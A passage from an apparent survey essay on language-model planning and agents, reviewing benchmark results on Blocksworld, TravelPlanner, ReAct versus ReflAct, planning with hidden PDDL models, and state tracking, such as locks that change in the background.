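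*When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) controls the comparison more tightly. It replaces a growing share of the names in 40 Blocksworld problems with meaningless tokens, while keeping each problem's states, rules and shortest solution the same. Qwen 2.5-72B, which isn't a reasoning-trained model, solved 67.5% of the problems with the original names, 47.5% with half the names replaced and 40.0% with all of them replaced. It never declined to answer, and the extra failures were all malformed or inapplicable actions.

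Debnath and colleagues also tried to estimate structural difficulty, which they defined as the length of the shortest plan. The best estimate came from a decades-old planning heuristic that leaves out everything an action makes false, so the next state is s ∪ add(a). Its ranking of problems had an average correlation of 0.93 with the true ranking across three domains. The estimate doesn't change when the names do, so it can't predict the drop from 67.5% to 40.0%.

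The size of that drop is quite uncertain because the test used only 40 problems. On separately generated problems, the same model did slightly better in Mystery Blocksworld (35%) than in the ordinary version (30%), and Debnath and colleagues have no explanation for this. They also told the model to return only the final actions, which left a model of this type little room to write out its checks. Their result supports the claim that names matter, but it doesn't test the objection that a model can check preconditions in its trace.

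Newer models vary widely on PlanBench's Mystery problems. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) reports scores of 0% for GPT-4o, 6.2% for GPT-5.2 and 60.5% for Claude 4.6 when the models plan directly. GPT-5.2's score is surprisingly low for a model released more than a year after o1-preview. Differences in the prompt or in how much the model reasoned could explain it, so the score is weak evidence of what GPT-5.2 can do.

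### Itineraries with many constraints

A travel plan has to satisfy many conditions at once. *TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 1,225 requests for trips of three, five or seven days. The agent has six search tools and a database of about four million records. Its plan must meet eight common-sense conditions, such as staying the minimum number of nights at each place, and up to four of the traveller's own, such as a budget. People wrote a valid plan for each request, so every request has at least one solution.

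GPT-4-Turbo met all the constraints in 0.6% of cases. When it received all the necessary information and only had to plan, it met them in 4.4%. Chain of thought didn't help GPT-3.5-Turbo, which scored 0.4% with it and 0.6% without it. In some failures, the agent wrote that it needed to keep costs down and then chose expensive options.

GPT-4-Turbo did much better on the constraints individually. With all the information supplied, it met 80.6% of the common-sense conditions, but only 15.2% of its plans met all eight. Errors compound across constraints, as they do across steps. Multiplying its pass rates for the eight conditions gives 8–14%, depending on the difficulty of the request, so assuming the conditions are independent predicts the result fairly well. Its weakest results were on conditions that involve the whole trip. On the hardest requests, it kept to the budget 25.1% of the time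 and met the minimum stay 30.1% of the time, although it never repeated an attraction.

Scores have since risen a great deal, though the best ones come from systems built around a model. In 2024, o1-preview solved 10% when given all the information, and 65% when a verifier sent its mistakes back. Albayaydh and colleagues still gave about 65% as the best result in July 2026, but *Decoupled Travel Planning with Behavior Forest* (2026) had already reported 94.4% on the 180 validation requests, or 91.7% when the agent also has to gather the information. In the same comparison, plain chain-of-thought prompting scored zero. The paper's system plans transport, accommodation, meals and attractions separately, each with its own constraints, while a shared budget tracks the total. It used DeepSeek-V3, GPT-3.5 and Mistral-7B, none of them recent.

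GPT-5-Chat, a newer model used without such a system, scores 38.7% with direct prompting and 39.5% with chain of thought in Wizwand's *Planning on TravelPlanner (Pass@1)*, a table of collected results. The measure may differ from the all-constraints rate that Xie and colleagues used, but the two prompts perform about equally well on it.

*TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a stricter benchmark, tested 15 agents on 533 solvable requests, using fixed rules to score nine kinds of constraint. GPT-5.6 met every applicable constraint in 46.2% of cases, and the median agent in 6.6%. Most of GPT-5.6's failures had little to do with whether the trip was possible. It passed at least 86.7% of the time on every kind of constraint except the traveller's unstated needs, where it passed 46.3%. For example, a trip with children has to include certain facilities that the request doesn't list. Many people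 would call an itinerary without them a poor plan, but a family could still follow it. Physical feasibility is still a serious problem for some models, though. The weakest agent failed 93.8% of the time on whether each day's journeys could be made in the time available.

### Frontier models and classical planners

The strongest evidence against a pessimistic reading of the argument comes from Corrêa and colleagues. They generated 360 new planning tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. Each model received the PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes. It had no tools, so it couldn't run a planner or simulate actions with code. VAL checked every plan, and valid plans of any length counted. The classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory for each task.

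These tasks are much harder than PlanBench's standard Blocksworld problems, which have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps. The new ones have up to 477 blocks, and some plans exceed 1,000 steps. Corrêa and colleagues also made an obfuscated version of every task, replacing all the names with random strings. The numbers of tasks solved were:

| System | Original names | Obfuscated names |
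|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (classical) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (classical) | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Scorpion Maidu and DecStar each won a track of the 2023 competition, so Gemini 3.1 Pro was up against strong opponents. Its overall lead depends on the mix of domains, however:

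| Domain | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, obfuscated | Scorpion Maidu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 34 | 31 | 29 |
| Childsnack | 44 | 40 | 23 |
| Floortile | 25 | 18 | 21 |
| Miconic | 36 | 35 | 45 |
| Rovers | 16 | 15 | 31 |
| Sokoban | 15 | 14 | 22 |
| Spanner | 45 | 44 | 30 |
| Transport | 30 | 34 | 33 |

Gemini does best in Childsnack, which involves making and serving sandwiches, and Spanner, which involves collecting spanners and tightening nuts. Plans in both domains repeat the same few actions many times. Without these two domains, Scorpion Maidu would lead 181 to 156. The independence assumption is least accurate for repetitive plans, since one correct routine can produce hundreds of correct steps.

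The obfuscated tasks test whether Gemini depends on familiar words. Its traces show that it often worked out the domain anyway, for example by recognising Sokoban from the grid and the pushing. It did this consistently in Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, so its training on those puzzles may have helped. But it never identified Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner, and its successes there fell by only 7, from 141, under obfuscation. In the four domains it recognised, they also fell by 7, from 104. A model can benefit from familiarity without mentioning it in its trace, but Gemini doesn't need to recognise the domain to do well.

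Reasoning models need far more computing power than classical planners. The classical planners ran on one processor core and typically needed seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 needs over 1,000 GiB of GPU memory. In the earlier o1 tests, Valmeekam and colleagues paid about $42 per 100 problems, compared with $0.65 for GPT-4o. The classical planner Fast Downward solved every problem in their main test sets in about an eighth of a second each on a personal computer. If someone has already written a task in PDDL, a classical planner is usually the sensible choice. A language model is more useful when no PDDL version exists, and it can also write the PDDL files for a planner to solve.

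### What is left of the argument

The results by Corrêa and colleagues show that a model's long plans won't necessarily fail because it has no built-in checker. GPT-5's longest valid plan was 1,729 steps, in Miconic, a domain about lifts. If errors are independent, a model can make only about one error in 2,500 steps on average to have an even chance of completing a plan that long. One success among many attempts doesn't prove that GPT-5 is that reliable, but a model that chose each action only because it sounded right would be very unlikely to get anywhere near 1,729 steps.

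The traces offer a partial explanation. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often used the universal algorithm that Stechly and colleagues had to write into their prompts for earlier models. The strategy wastes moves but makes preconditions easier to track, because every block is clear once all the blocks are on the table.

The conclusion about guarantees still holds, since Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to give a valid plan for 115 of the 360 tasks. When a classical planner runs out of time, it returns no plan, so nobody acts on a bad one. A language model can return a complete, well-written plan with an inapplicable action at step 80, and the user needs VAL or a similar program to find it. The argument is therefore a good reason to check a model's plans, though it gives little reason to expect most of them to be wrong.

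Even for one model, the amount of checking a plan needs also depends on the task. *LiveGeo* (2026) tests agents on geographic tasks, including planning journeys with tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 97.1% on judging whether a trip was feasible, but only about 19–21% on most measures of the route it then produced. In the PDDL tasks, the prompt contained every fact and rule the model needed. An agent planning a journey has to find many of them first, and its route can fail because of a fact it never looked up, however carefully it reasons about the rest.

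## Reasoning between actions

An online agent can look for information it lacks. In ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated house, the agent might have to put a clean bar of soap on a countertop without knowing where any soap is. It can open one cabinet, see only a soap bottle, and try the next, whereas a plan written offline would have to guess the right cabinet.

Writing a thought between actions should help an agent use what it observes. If the agent believed the soap was in cabinet 1 but finds only a bottle there, it can note this and look elsewhere before the mistake affects more steps. But a wrong thought also stays in the context and can mislead later actions.

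Yao and colleagues saw both effects when they tested ReAct on questions that need facts from several Wikipedia pages. They read 200 of PaLM-540B's traces, half of them with correct answers. Invented facts or reasoning caused 56% of the failures with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, where the model can't look anything up, and none of the failures with ReAct. But reasoning errors caused 47% of ReAct's failures, compared with 16% for chain of thought, and the model often got stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions when using ReAct. Overall, ReAct answered slightly fewer questions correctly (27.4% against 29.4%).

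### The original results

ALFWorld has six types of task, such as heating an object and putting it somewhere, or examining something under a lamp. Some tasks take an expert more than 50 steps. For each type, Yao and colleagues wrote three example runs and combined them into six prompts of two examples each. They made a second set by deleting the thoughts from the same examples. On 134 new games, PaLM-540B succeeded 71% of the time with its best ReAct prompt, which included thoughts, and 45% with its best prompt without them. The six ReAct prompts averaged 57%, and even the worst scored 48%.

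The best prompt with thoughts scored 26 points higher than the best prompt without them. The paper's abstract gives a larger gain of 34 points, but that is over BUTLER, an older agent trained on 100,000 expert runs for each type of task.

The other test was WebShop, a simulated shop with 1.18 million products. The agent must buy a product that fits a request, such as a nightstand with drawers and a nickel finish for under $140. PaLM-540B met every requirement in 40.0% of cases with thoughts and 30.1% without. Expert human shoppers did so in 59.6%.

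### The dispute over the examples

Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, argued that ReAct's success comes mainly from the similarity between the examples in the prompt and the task. The same team extended the work in *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025), which added WebShop and a baseline without thoughts. They changed one feature of the ReAct prompt at a time. These are some of the success rates on ALFWorld:

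| Prompt | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No thoughts | 34.3% | 44.0% | 70.0% | 43.3% |
| ReAct | 27.6% | 50.7% | 26.7% | 56.6% |
| All thoughts moved to the start | 46.6% | 61.9% | 40.0% | 50.0% |
| Thoughts replaced by a stock phrase | 30.0% | 41.0% | 36.6% | 30.0% |
| Objects in the examples renamed | 1.6% | 47.6% | 10.0% | 50.0% |
| One example from another task type | 28.3% | 17.9% | 20.0% | 60.0% |
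| Both examples from another task type | 1.6% | 5.2% | 3.3% | 6.6% |

The last row is the best evidence for their argument, since every model's score collapsed. But part of the collapse may have a simpler explanation. The basic prompt has only a one-line introduction to the game before the examples, so the model learns the game's commands from the examples. In this test, an agent with a heating task saw two examples of putting an object somewhere. It may never have seen the command for heating, and the game returns "Nothing happens" when it doesn't recognise a command. One example of the right type was enough to bring GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude back to their ReAct scores. However, Claude's score collapsed even though its prompt included extra instructions on how to write actions.

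A different test by Bhambri and colleagues avoids this problem. They showed GPT-3.5-Instruct examples of putting one object somewhere and then asked it to put two there. The examples contained every command it needed, but its success rate fell from 52% to 9%. So this model did depend heavily on examples that closely matched the task.

Similarity can't explain the original gain from thoughts, however, because Yao and colleagues used the same examples with and without thoughts. The first two rows of the table test that gain more fairly, and their results are split. Thoughts helped GPT-3.5-Instruct and Claude and hurt the other two models. GPT-4's 43-point loss is too large to be chance, even though it played only 60 games. The smaller differences for GPT-4 and Claude mean little. Bhambri and colleagues report 95% confidence intervals of about ±10 points for mid-range scores, but that width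 is right for 100 games, and for 60 it should be nearly ±13.

The claim that the content of the thoughts barely matters also doesn't hold for every model. Replacing the thoughts with a phrase such as "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step by step" didn't lower GPT-4's success rate, but it cut Claude's from 56.6% to 30.0%. GPT-4 did much better, at 60.0%, when the examples included two invalid actions and the game's "Nothing happens" reply.

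Other researchers got very different results with ReAct. GPT-4o scored zero on ALFWorld with every prompt Bhambri and colleagues tried, because it wrote explanations before its actions and the program reading its output rejected it. *ReSpAct* (2024) reports an average of 79.4% for GPT-4o with ReAct. In *ReflAct* (2025), Kim, Rhee and colleagues got 85.1% with thoughts and 76.1% without, and thoughts helped all four models they tested. Their appendix prints only one ALFWorld example, for a task of putting an object somewhere. They seem to have used it for all six types of task, and if so, GPT-4o doesn't need examples that closely match the task.

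The WebShop results are even harder to interpret, because no model that Bhambri and colleagues tested scored above 8% with any prompt, which left little room for thoughts to help or hurt. They suggest that scores were low because their randomly chosen requests resembled the examples less than the original requests did. But ReAct scored 28% as a baseline in *DICE* (2025) and 29% in *Reflect before Act* (2025), so something else in the setup probably contributed.

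The tests show that older models relied on close examples, but they don't show that thoughts are useless. The benefit of thoughts varies with the model and the environment. In the MetaAct experiments, acting without thoughts succeeded more often than ReAct in two of four environments. The evidence for spreading thoughts between actions is weaker than the evidence for using thoughts at all. Moving all the thoughts to the start helped three of the four models in the table. Kim and colleagues also tried a version that plans once and then acts without further thoughts, and on ALFWorld it matched or slightly beat ReAct with every model.

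Bhambri and colleagues found that when GPT-3.5-Instruct wrote a thought in ALFWorld, its next action was invalid 40% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

### Checking every action against a hidden model

ALFWorld lets an agent try again after an invalid action. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues built a stricter test, in which each task has a hidden PDDL model that determines whether each action is applicable. The language model is given only a plain English description, which GPT-5 wrote from the PDDL files and the researchers checked by hand.

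There are 50 tasks, ten in each of five domains. Blocksworld, Gripper (a robot carries balls between rooms) and Logistics (trucks and planes deliver packages) are standard domains. The server and hospital domains are new, so the models are unlikely to have seen them in training. Two tasks in each domain have no solution. The shortest valid plans for the other 40 range from 2 to 63 actions.

The researchers tested GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Gemini 2.0 Flash, none of them trained to reason. Each model tried every task once with each of six offline prompting strategies and three online agent designs, for a total of 1,800 episodes. Besides direct prompting, chain of thought and plan-and-solve, the offline strategies were:

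- Step-Back, in which the model first writes down 6–12 constraints and principles.
- Self-Refine, in which the model criticises its draft for errors such as wrong names or formatting and then revises it.
- Tree of Thoughts, in which the model proposes several short continuations of a plan, scores them and keeps the best two.

Online, Reflexion adds to ReAct a memory of lessons from badly formatted calls, and Critic has a second call to the same model approve each action before it runs. The success rates on the 40 solvable tasks were:

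| Method | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Flash-Lite | Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 12.5% | 57.5% | 25.0% | 45.0% |
| Chain of thought | 27.5% | 77.5% | 22.5% | 62.5% |
| Plan-and-solve | 17.5% | 75.0% | 22.5% | 65.0% |
| Step-Back | 20.0% | 57.5% | 20.0% | 57.5% |
| Self-Refine | 7.5% | 57.5% | 22.5% | 50.0% |
| Tree of Thoughts | 17.5% | 42.5% | 15.0% | 35.0% |
| ReAct (online) | 7.5% | 40.0% | 12.5% | 32.5% |
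| Reflexion (online) | 7.5% | 35.0% | 12.5% | 27.5% |
| Critic (online) | 0.0% | 35.0% | 10.0% | 32.5% |

Chain of thought raised GPT-4o's success rate by 20 points. It solved nine tasks that direct prompting had failed and failed one that direct prompting had solved. If the two methods were equally good, each of those ten tasks would be like a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would happen with probability

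2 × (1 + 10)/2¹⁰ ≈ 0.02.

That would usually count as significant. But the study compares strategies with direct prompting 20 times, so about one comparison in 20 would pass the usual 0.05 threshold by chance. The correction that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues used requires the smallest of the 20 probabilities to be below 0.05/20 = 0.0025, and no gain passed. With 40 tasks, a strategy needs a gain of at least 25 points to pass, even if it solves every task that direct prompting solved. Chain of thought produced no gain for Flash-Lite. It may well have helped GPT-4o, but the test was too small to confirm that.

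Tree of Thoughts used the most tokens, about 22 times as many as direct prompting, and lowered the success rates of three models. Step-Back makes the model write down the constraints first, but it did not change GPT-4o's success rate.

The immediate cause of most failures was an inapplicable action. Offline, 89% of the failed plans for solvable tasks contained one. Online, where such an action ends the episode, it accounted for 84% of the failures. Including unsolvable tasks, about 70% of online episodes ended this way. The average online episode had 5.8 actions, so roughly one action in eight was inapplicable.

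The agents could query the current state at any time, and their instructions advised them to do so when unsure. But they queried it before only 7.3% of their actions, and in 58% of the episodes with at least one action, the agent never queried it. Critic didn't help much because it read the same history as the agent and couldn't query the state either. Violations ended 66% of its solvable episodes, compared with 67% for ReAct, and another 15% ran out of budget because its rejections used up calls.

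The systems also identified only 32 of the 360 episodes where the task was impossible, and 13 of those 32 were on a single Gripper task in which the robot can never pick up a ball. They wrongly declared a task unsolvable in only one of 1,440 episodes.

### Why acting need never do worse than planning

The drop from offline to online looks odd, since an online agent has more options. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues proved that, in an environment like theirs, for any offline planner there is an online agent that does at least as well. The agent works as follows:

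1. It makes c calls that fetch everything in the offline description. Here c is 4: the task overview, the objects, the actions and the current state.
2. It works out a complete plan π in its own reasoning, just as the offline planner would.
3. It carries out the actions in π one by one and declares that it has finished.

This takes c + |π| + 1 calls, where |π| is the number of actions. The four-step server task uses 9 of the 20 allowed calls. The simulator starts in the same state and applies the same transition function as the offline check, so a plan that is valid offline also reaches the goal online. If the plan is wrong, the offline planner would have scored zero, so the agent can't score lower. If the planner declares the task unsolvable, the agent does too.

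GPT-4o solved 77.5% of the tasks offline with chain of thought, so an agent built on it could in principle have done as well online, but the agent solved only 40%. The proof rules out the environment as the cause of this gap. The remaining possible causes are how the agent presents the task to the model, what it chooses to look up, and when it commits to an action.

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues think the agents commit too early, taking one action at a time before they have a full plan. The lack of state queries can't explain the drop, because offline planners make none. Their explanation is plausible but untested, since they didn't try an agent told to plan everything first. Their prompt may have caused some of the problem, because it tells the agent to propose one action at a time. Running the agent from the proof would be an easy follow-up.

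The proof depends on the agent being able to learn everything at the start and on actions having predictable effects. In many real tasks, neither condition holds. An offline planner in ALFWorld can't know where the soap is, so acting has a much bigger advantage there. The study also removes much of that advantage by making violations fatal, as its authors acknowledge. The agent receives only a confirmation after a successful action and gets no second chance after an inapplicable one. This rule is reasonable for switching off a live server but too harsh for opening a cabinet.

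The results also come from single runs of older models. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have succeeded on much longer offline plans, which suggests that newer models would score higher, but this doesn't show whether they would still do worse online than offline.

### When a thought doesn't match the state

Kim and colleagues looked more closely at how thoughts go wrong. In their notation, an agent with context c first samples a thought τ and then samples its action from π(a | c ⊕ τ), where ⊕ means that the thought goes on the end of the context. The thought can change the probabilities of the actions a great deal. They measured this with entropy,

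H = −Σ π(a) log π(a),

summed over the possible actions. Entropy is high when an agent spreads its probability over many actions and low when it strongly favours one. For Llama-3.1-8B in ALFWorld, the average was 1.23 without thoughts and 0.30 with them. If the logarithms are natural, that is like going from an even choice among 3.4 actions to one among 1.3.

A thought makes the agent more decisive, whether or not the thought is right. In a task where the agent had to heat an apple, it became more likely to choose an inappropriate action when Kim and colleagues inserted a thought with false information. On both GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, ReAct failed some games that the same model won without thoughts, although it won more overall.

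A run in ScienceWorld, a text game about school science, shows how this happens. The agent has to boil some lead. It sees a cup of lead on a table and writes, "Now that I have lead, I need to heat it to boil it". It then teleports to the foundry without picking up the cup. Going to the foundry is a sensible next step and an applicable action, but the agent has no lead with it to heat.

Their remedy, ReflAct, changes what the agent writes. ReAct's instruction asks the model to think about the current condition and plan future actions. ReflAct asks it to "reflect on the agent's state in relation to the task goal" and then act. In the example run, the thought "Now I find a spraybottle 2. Next, I need to take it" becomes a statement that the agent is at cabinet 2, has found the bottle and is closer to putting it on the toilet. The ALFWorld success rates were:

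| Model | No thoughts | ReAct | One plan at the start | ReflAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.1% | 85.1% | 85.8% | 93.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43.3% | 53.0% | 59.0% | 66.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.6% | 29.1% | 30.6% | 60.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 53.7% | 81.3% | 81.3% | 83.6% |

Kim and colleagues summarise this as a 36.4% improvement over ReAct, which is the average of the four models' relative gains. Most of it comes from Llama-3.1-8B, whose score more than doubled. Llama-3.1-70B gained 2.3 points, or three games out of 134. In all three environments they used, ReflAct also lowered the share of actions that produced an error.

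The useful part of reasoning between actions seems to be working out how the current state bears on the goal. Llama-3.1-8B did worse than with ReAct when it only had to state its situation, its goal or both. Yao and colleagues had found something similar in 2022. When they limited PaLM-540B's thoughts to the current goal and what remained to be done, its best score on ALFWorld fell from 71% to 53%.

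ReflAct doesn't prevent every violation, but it can help an agent recover. In one run, an agent holding a lettuce at a countertop tried to cool it with the fridge, and the game returned "Nothing happens". The agent then wrote that it had to be at the fridge, went there and cooled the lettuce.

### What a success rate leaves out

Newer agents are far better at interactive tasks than any of the models above. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like environments that an agent must figure out by acting in them. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and frontier models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. These results are strong evidence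 that language models can use observations to choose their next action. The 30-point difference between setups also shows that the software around a model still greatly affects its performance.

Progress with robots is less complete. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, published in November 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave general-purpose language models control of a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best model was again GPT-6.2 Astra, which succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes.

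Neither success rate measures how many individual actions broke a constraint. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and each attempt at a step has an independent 20% chance of being inapplicable. If the agent can try each step up to three times and a failed attempt changes nothing, it completes a step with probability 1 − 0.2³ = 0.992 and the whole task with probability 0.992²⁰, or about 85%. If the first inapplicable action ends the episode, the same agent, with the same violation rate per action, finishes the task with probability 0.8²⁰, or about 1%.

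A high success rate can therefore mean that an agent rarely attempts impossible actions, or that it attempts many and recovers. The two may be equally good in a game, but a real robot can do damage in a failed attempt. To tell them apart, researchers need a record of every attempted action and a model of the task to check it against. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues had both, but the models they tested are now old.

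## Keeping track of a changing state

An action's preconditions have to hold when the agent acts. By then, the agent's own actions and outside events may have changed the state several times, so the description at the top of the prompt can be out of date. To find the current state, the agent has to apply the update rule from planning once for every change, removing the facts that the change makes false and adding those it makes true.

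Suppose a folder contains two files, alpha and beta, and an agent may move only unlocked files. Alpha starts locked and beta unlocked. A background job sometimes toggles a file's lock, locking an unlocked file or unlocking a locked one.

| Event | Fact removed | Fact added | Files the agent can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | beta |
| Job toggles alpha | alpha locked | alpha unlocked | alpha, beta |
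| Agent locks beta | beta unlocked | beta locked | alpha |
| Job toggles beta | beta locked | beta unlocked | alpha, beta |
| Job toggles beta | beta unlocked | beta locked | alpha |

An agent that relied on the starting state would now try to move beta and leave alpha alone, and both choices would be wrong.

Toggles are harder to track than ordinary commands. After "lock beta", beta is locked whatever happened before, so the command wipes out any earlier mistake. A toggle preserves the mistake, because the agent has to know the old value to work out the new one. If an agent misses each toggle with independent probability m, it is right about a file after k toggles only if it missed an even number of them. The probability of that is

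(1 + (1 − 2m)^k)/2.

When m is 0.1, the agent is right 90% of the time after one toggle and about 60% of the time after seven, which is not much better than guessing.

### Questions about a single change

ACPBench, the 2024 benchmark by Kokel and colleagues, tests the parts of this skill separately in 13 planning domains. An applicability question describes a state and asks whether an action is possible in it. In one domain, eight people each have one item, and the model has to judge whether Zoe can trade her guitar for Dave's ice skates. A progression question asks what is true after an action. A validation question gives a whole sequence and asks whether it is malformed, contains an inapplicable action, runs but misses the goal, or is a valid plan. These are scores on the multiple-choice versions, which have four options, after two worked examples:

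| Model | Applicability | Progression | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.2% | 90.0% | 53.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 86.9% | 93.8% | 62.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.4% | 96.2% | 63.1% |

Validation requires both of the other skills at every step, which gives more chances for error. The question format also matters, since o1-preview got 90.0% on yes-or-no validation questions.

Models are much worse at naming the possible actions than at recognising one. A later version of the benchmark, *ACPBench Hard*, asks open-ended questions instead of giving options. Its abstract concludes that the models tested lacked "even the most basic capability" of identifying which actions a state allows.

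Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, gave these harder questions to 11 newer open-weight models with up to 27 billion parameters. They wanted to know whether planning is one ability or several. The statistical model that fitted best had two, with the probability of a correct answer given by

p = σ(θ₁ − b₁) · σ(θ₂ − b₂).

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are a model's two abilities, b₁ and b₂ are the question's difficulty on each, and σ converts any number to a probability. Because the two terms are multiplied, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other.

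The first ability covers applicability, progression and validation. It improved with model size and with chain of thought, although applicability remained the hardest of the three. The second, which covers questions about what can ever be reached from a state, hardly improved. This fits Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues' earlier finding that agents rarely recognised an impossible task. Frontier models may do better on both abilities, since the largest model tested was fairly small.

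Making the updates explicit can also help. *ProRAC* (2025) has a language model work through the state changes one at a time before it answers. Across six ACPBench domains, GPT-4o averaged 82% on applicability with ordinary chain-of-thought examples and 97% with this method. On validation, which tests whole plans, its average fell from 62% to 58%. ACPBench has only about ten questions of each type per domain, so the drop means little, but there is no sign that the method helped with whole plans.

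### Longer histories

ActionReasoningBench, another benchmark from 2024, has separate questions on state tracking and on whether an action can be executed. Models of that period did worse as the sequences of actions grew longer.

Newer models still have this problem. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) tests it with computer code, where each line may change the value of some variables. The model reads a program and its input and has to predict the result without running anything. In one of the 400 cases, a loop goes through a string of 1,002 characters, and the model has to give the values of three variables after 501 rounds. The accuracies include:

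| Model | Output, shorter run | Output, longer run | State inside a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal reasoning | 46.2% | 32.9% | 7.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, high reasoning | 91.5% | 71.0% | 52.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, no reasoning | 19.2% | 14.5% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, high reasoning | 82.0% | 44.2% | 16.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, no reasoning | 12.2% | 13.0% | 0.0% |

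Models track state much better with reasoning, especially inside a loop, as Merrill and Sabharwal's theory would suggest. But even with high reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol got about a third of the states inside loops wrong.

The drop in scores doesn't isolate the effect of length, because a longer input can also make the program take different branches or produce larger numbers, and the questions about states require several values at once. Still, the Python programs were identical in the shorter and longer runs, and among models with high reasoning, 339 answers went from correct to wrong with the longer input, while only 26 went from wrong to correct.

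A model can get a long history wrong even if it updates the state perfectly. *Debugging code world models* (2026) studies a language model trained to predict how a program's state changes as it runs. The model had to track five items through a long series of swaps, writing each command and the full state after it. Its accuracy collapsed beyond 64 steps. When the researchers supplied the correct commands and left only the state updates to the model, it was still 90% accurate at 128 steps. In most of the failures, therefore, the model first wrote a wrong command and then updated the state correctly for that command. Writing out the full state at every step made the 90% accuracy possible.

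### Predicting success for an impossible action

An agent can also use a second call to a language model to predict what it will observe after an action, then choose a different action if the predicted result is bad. *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) presents such a predictor for ALFWorld and ScienceWorld. The predictor retrieves the results of similar past actions and keeps a list of rules learned from its mistakes. With these results and rules, Gemma-4-26B predicted ALFWorld's next message word for word 52.9% of the time, compared with 3.6% without them.

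Two examples in the paper show a weakness in predicting from past cases. In ALFWorld, the agent proposed taking a second soap bottle from a bin. The predictor had retrieved a successful pickup of another bottle and predicted that this one would work too, but the game returned "Nothing happens". In ScienceWorld, the predictor expected a yellow wire to connect a light bulb to a switch, but the game didn't accept the command. The past cases were relevant, but they didn't reveal the condition that made these actions impossible. Zhang and colleagues chose the examples to illustrate the problem, so they don't show how often it happens.

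A wrong prediction can be worse than none. Without predictions, GPT-5.4-mini using ReAct completed 49.3% of ALFWorld tasks within five attempts. Two earlier prediction methods lowered this to 41.8% and 38.8%. The new system, which shows the agent only its most confident predictions, raised it to 50.7%, a gain of two tasks out of 134. A predictor has to be very accurate to help an agent that can already infer most effects from the history.

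### Locks that change in the background

The experiments so far mostly involve asking a model about the state. *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) examined how state tracking affects what an agent does. The environment resembles the folder above, with three log files and a report. The agent has to archive every unlocked log file, never touch a locked one, and leave the report locked at the end. It gets eight turns with one command each. The first message gives the lock state of every file. After the second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job toggles a random file's lock and announces which file changed, but not whether it is now locked.

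All the observations and commands stay in the prompt, so the agent always has enough information to work out the locks. It can also spend a turn checking one. Mouseli and Moayedi define the violation rate as the share of attempts to move or delete a file in the log folder that target a locked one. They tested two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, whose reasoning they could switch on and off. They also varied how much of the agent's earlier writing stayed in the prompt:

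| Reasoning before each command | Earlier text kept | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Commands only | 22.8% | 15.2% |
| Yes | Commands only | 1.9% | 4.8% |
| Yes | Commands and short notes | 2.3% | 3.7% |
| Yes | Everything, including reasoning | 1.4% | 3.4% |

Reasoning before each command cut Qwen3-8B's violation rate by 20.9 percentage points even though the system deleted the reasoning after every turn. Keeping it lowered the rate by only another 0.5 points, which could easily be chance. Reasoning also raised the share of episodes in which Qwen3-8B completed the whole task without touching a locked file from 44% to 74–76%, so the agents weren't avoiding violations by doing nothing.

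Here, Qwen3-8B checked locks about three times per episode without reasoning and only about one and a half times with it, so a lack of checking doesn't explain why the agents without reasoning failed either. The agents tested by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, by contrast, rarely queried the state.

This is strong evidence that reasoning at the moment of action can improve compliance, at least for these two models in one toy environment. Both models come from the same developer, and a real agent may have to work from a summary of its history instead of the full record. Reasoning reduced violations at every size of Qwen3 from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, but the reduction was smaller at 14 billion (11.5 points) than at 4 and 8 billion (about 20 points). Larger models may benefit less in a task this simple because they make fewer mistakes without reasoning.

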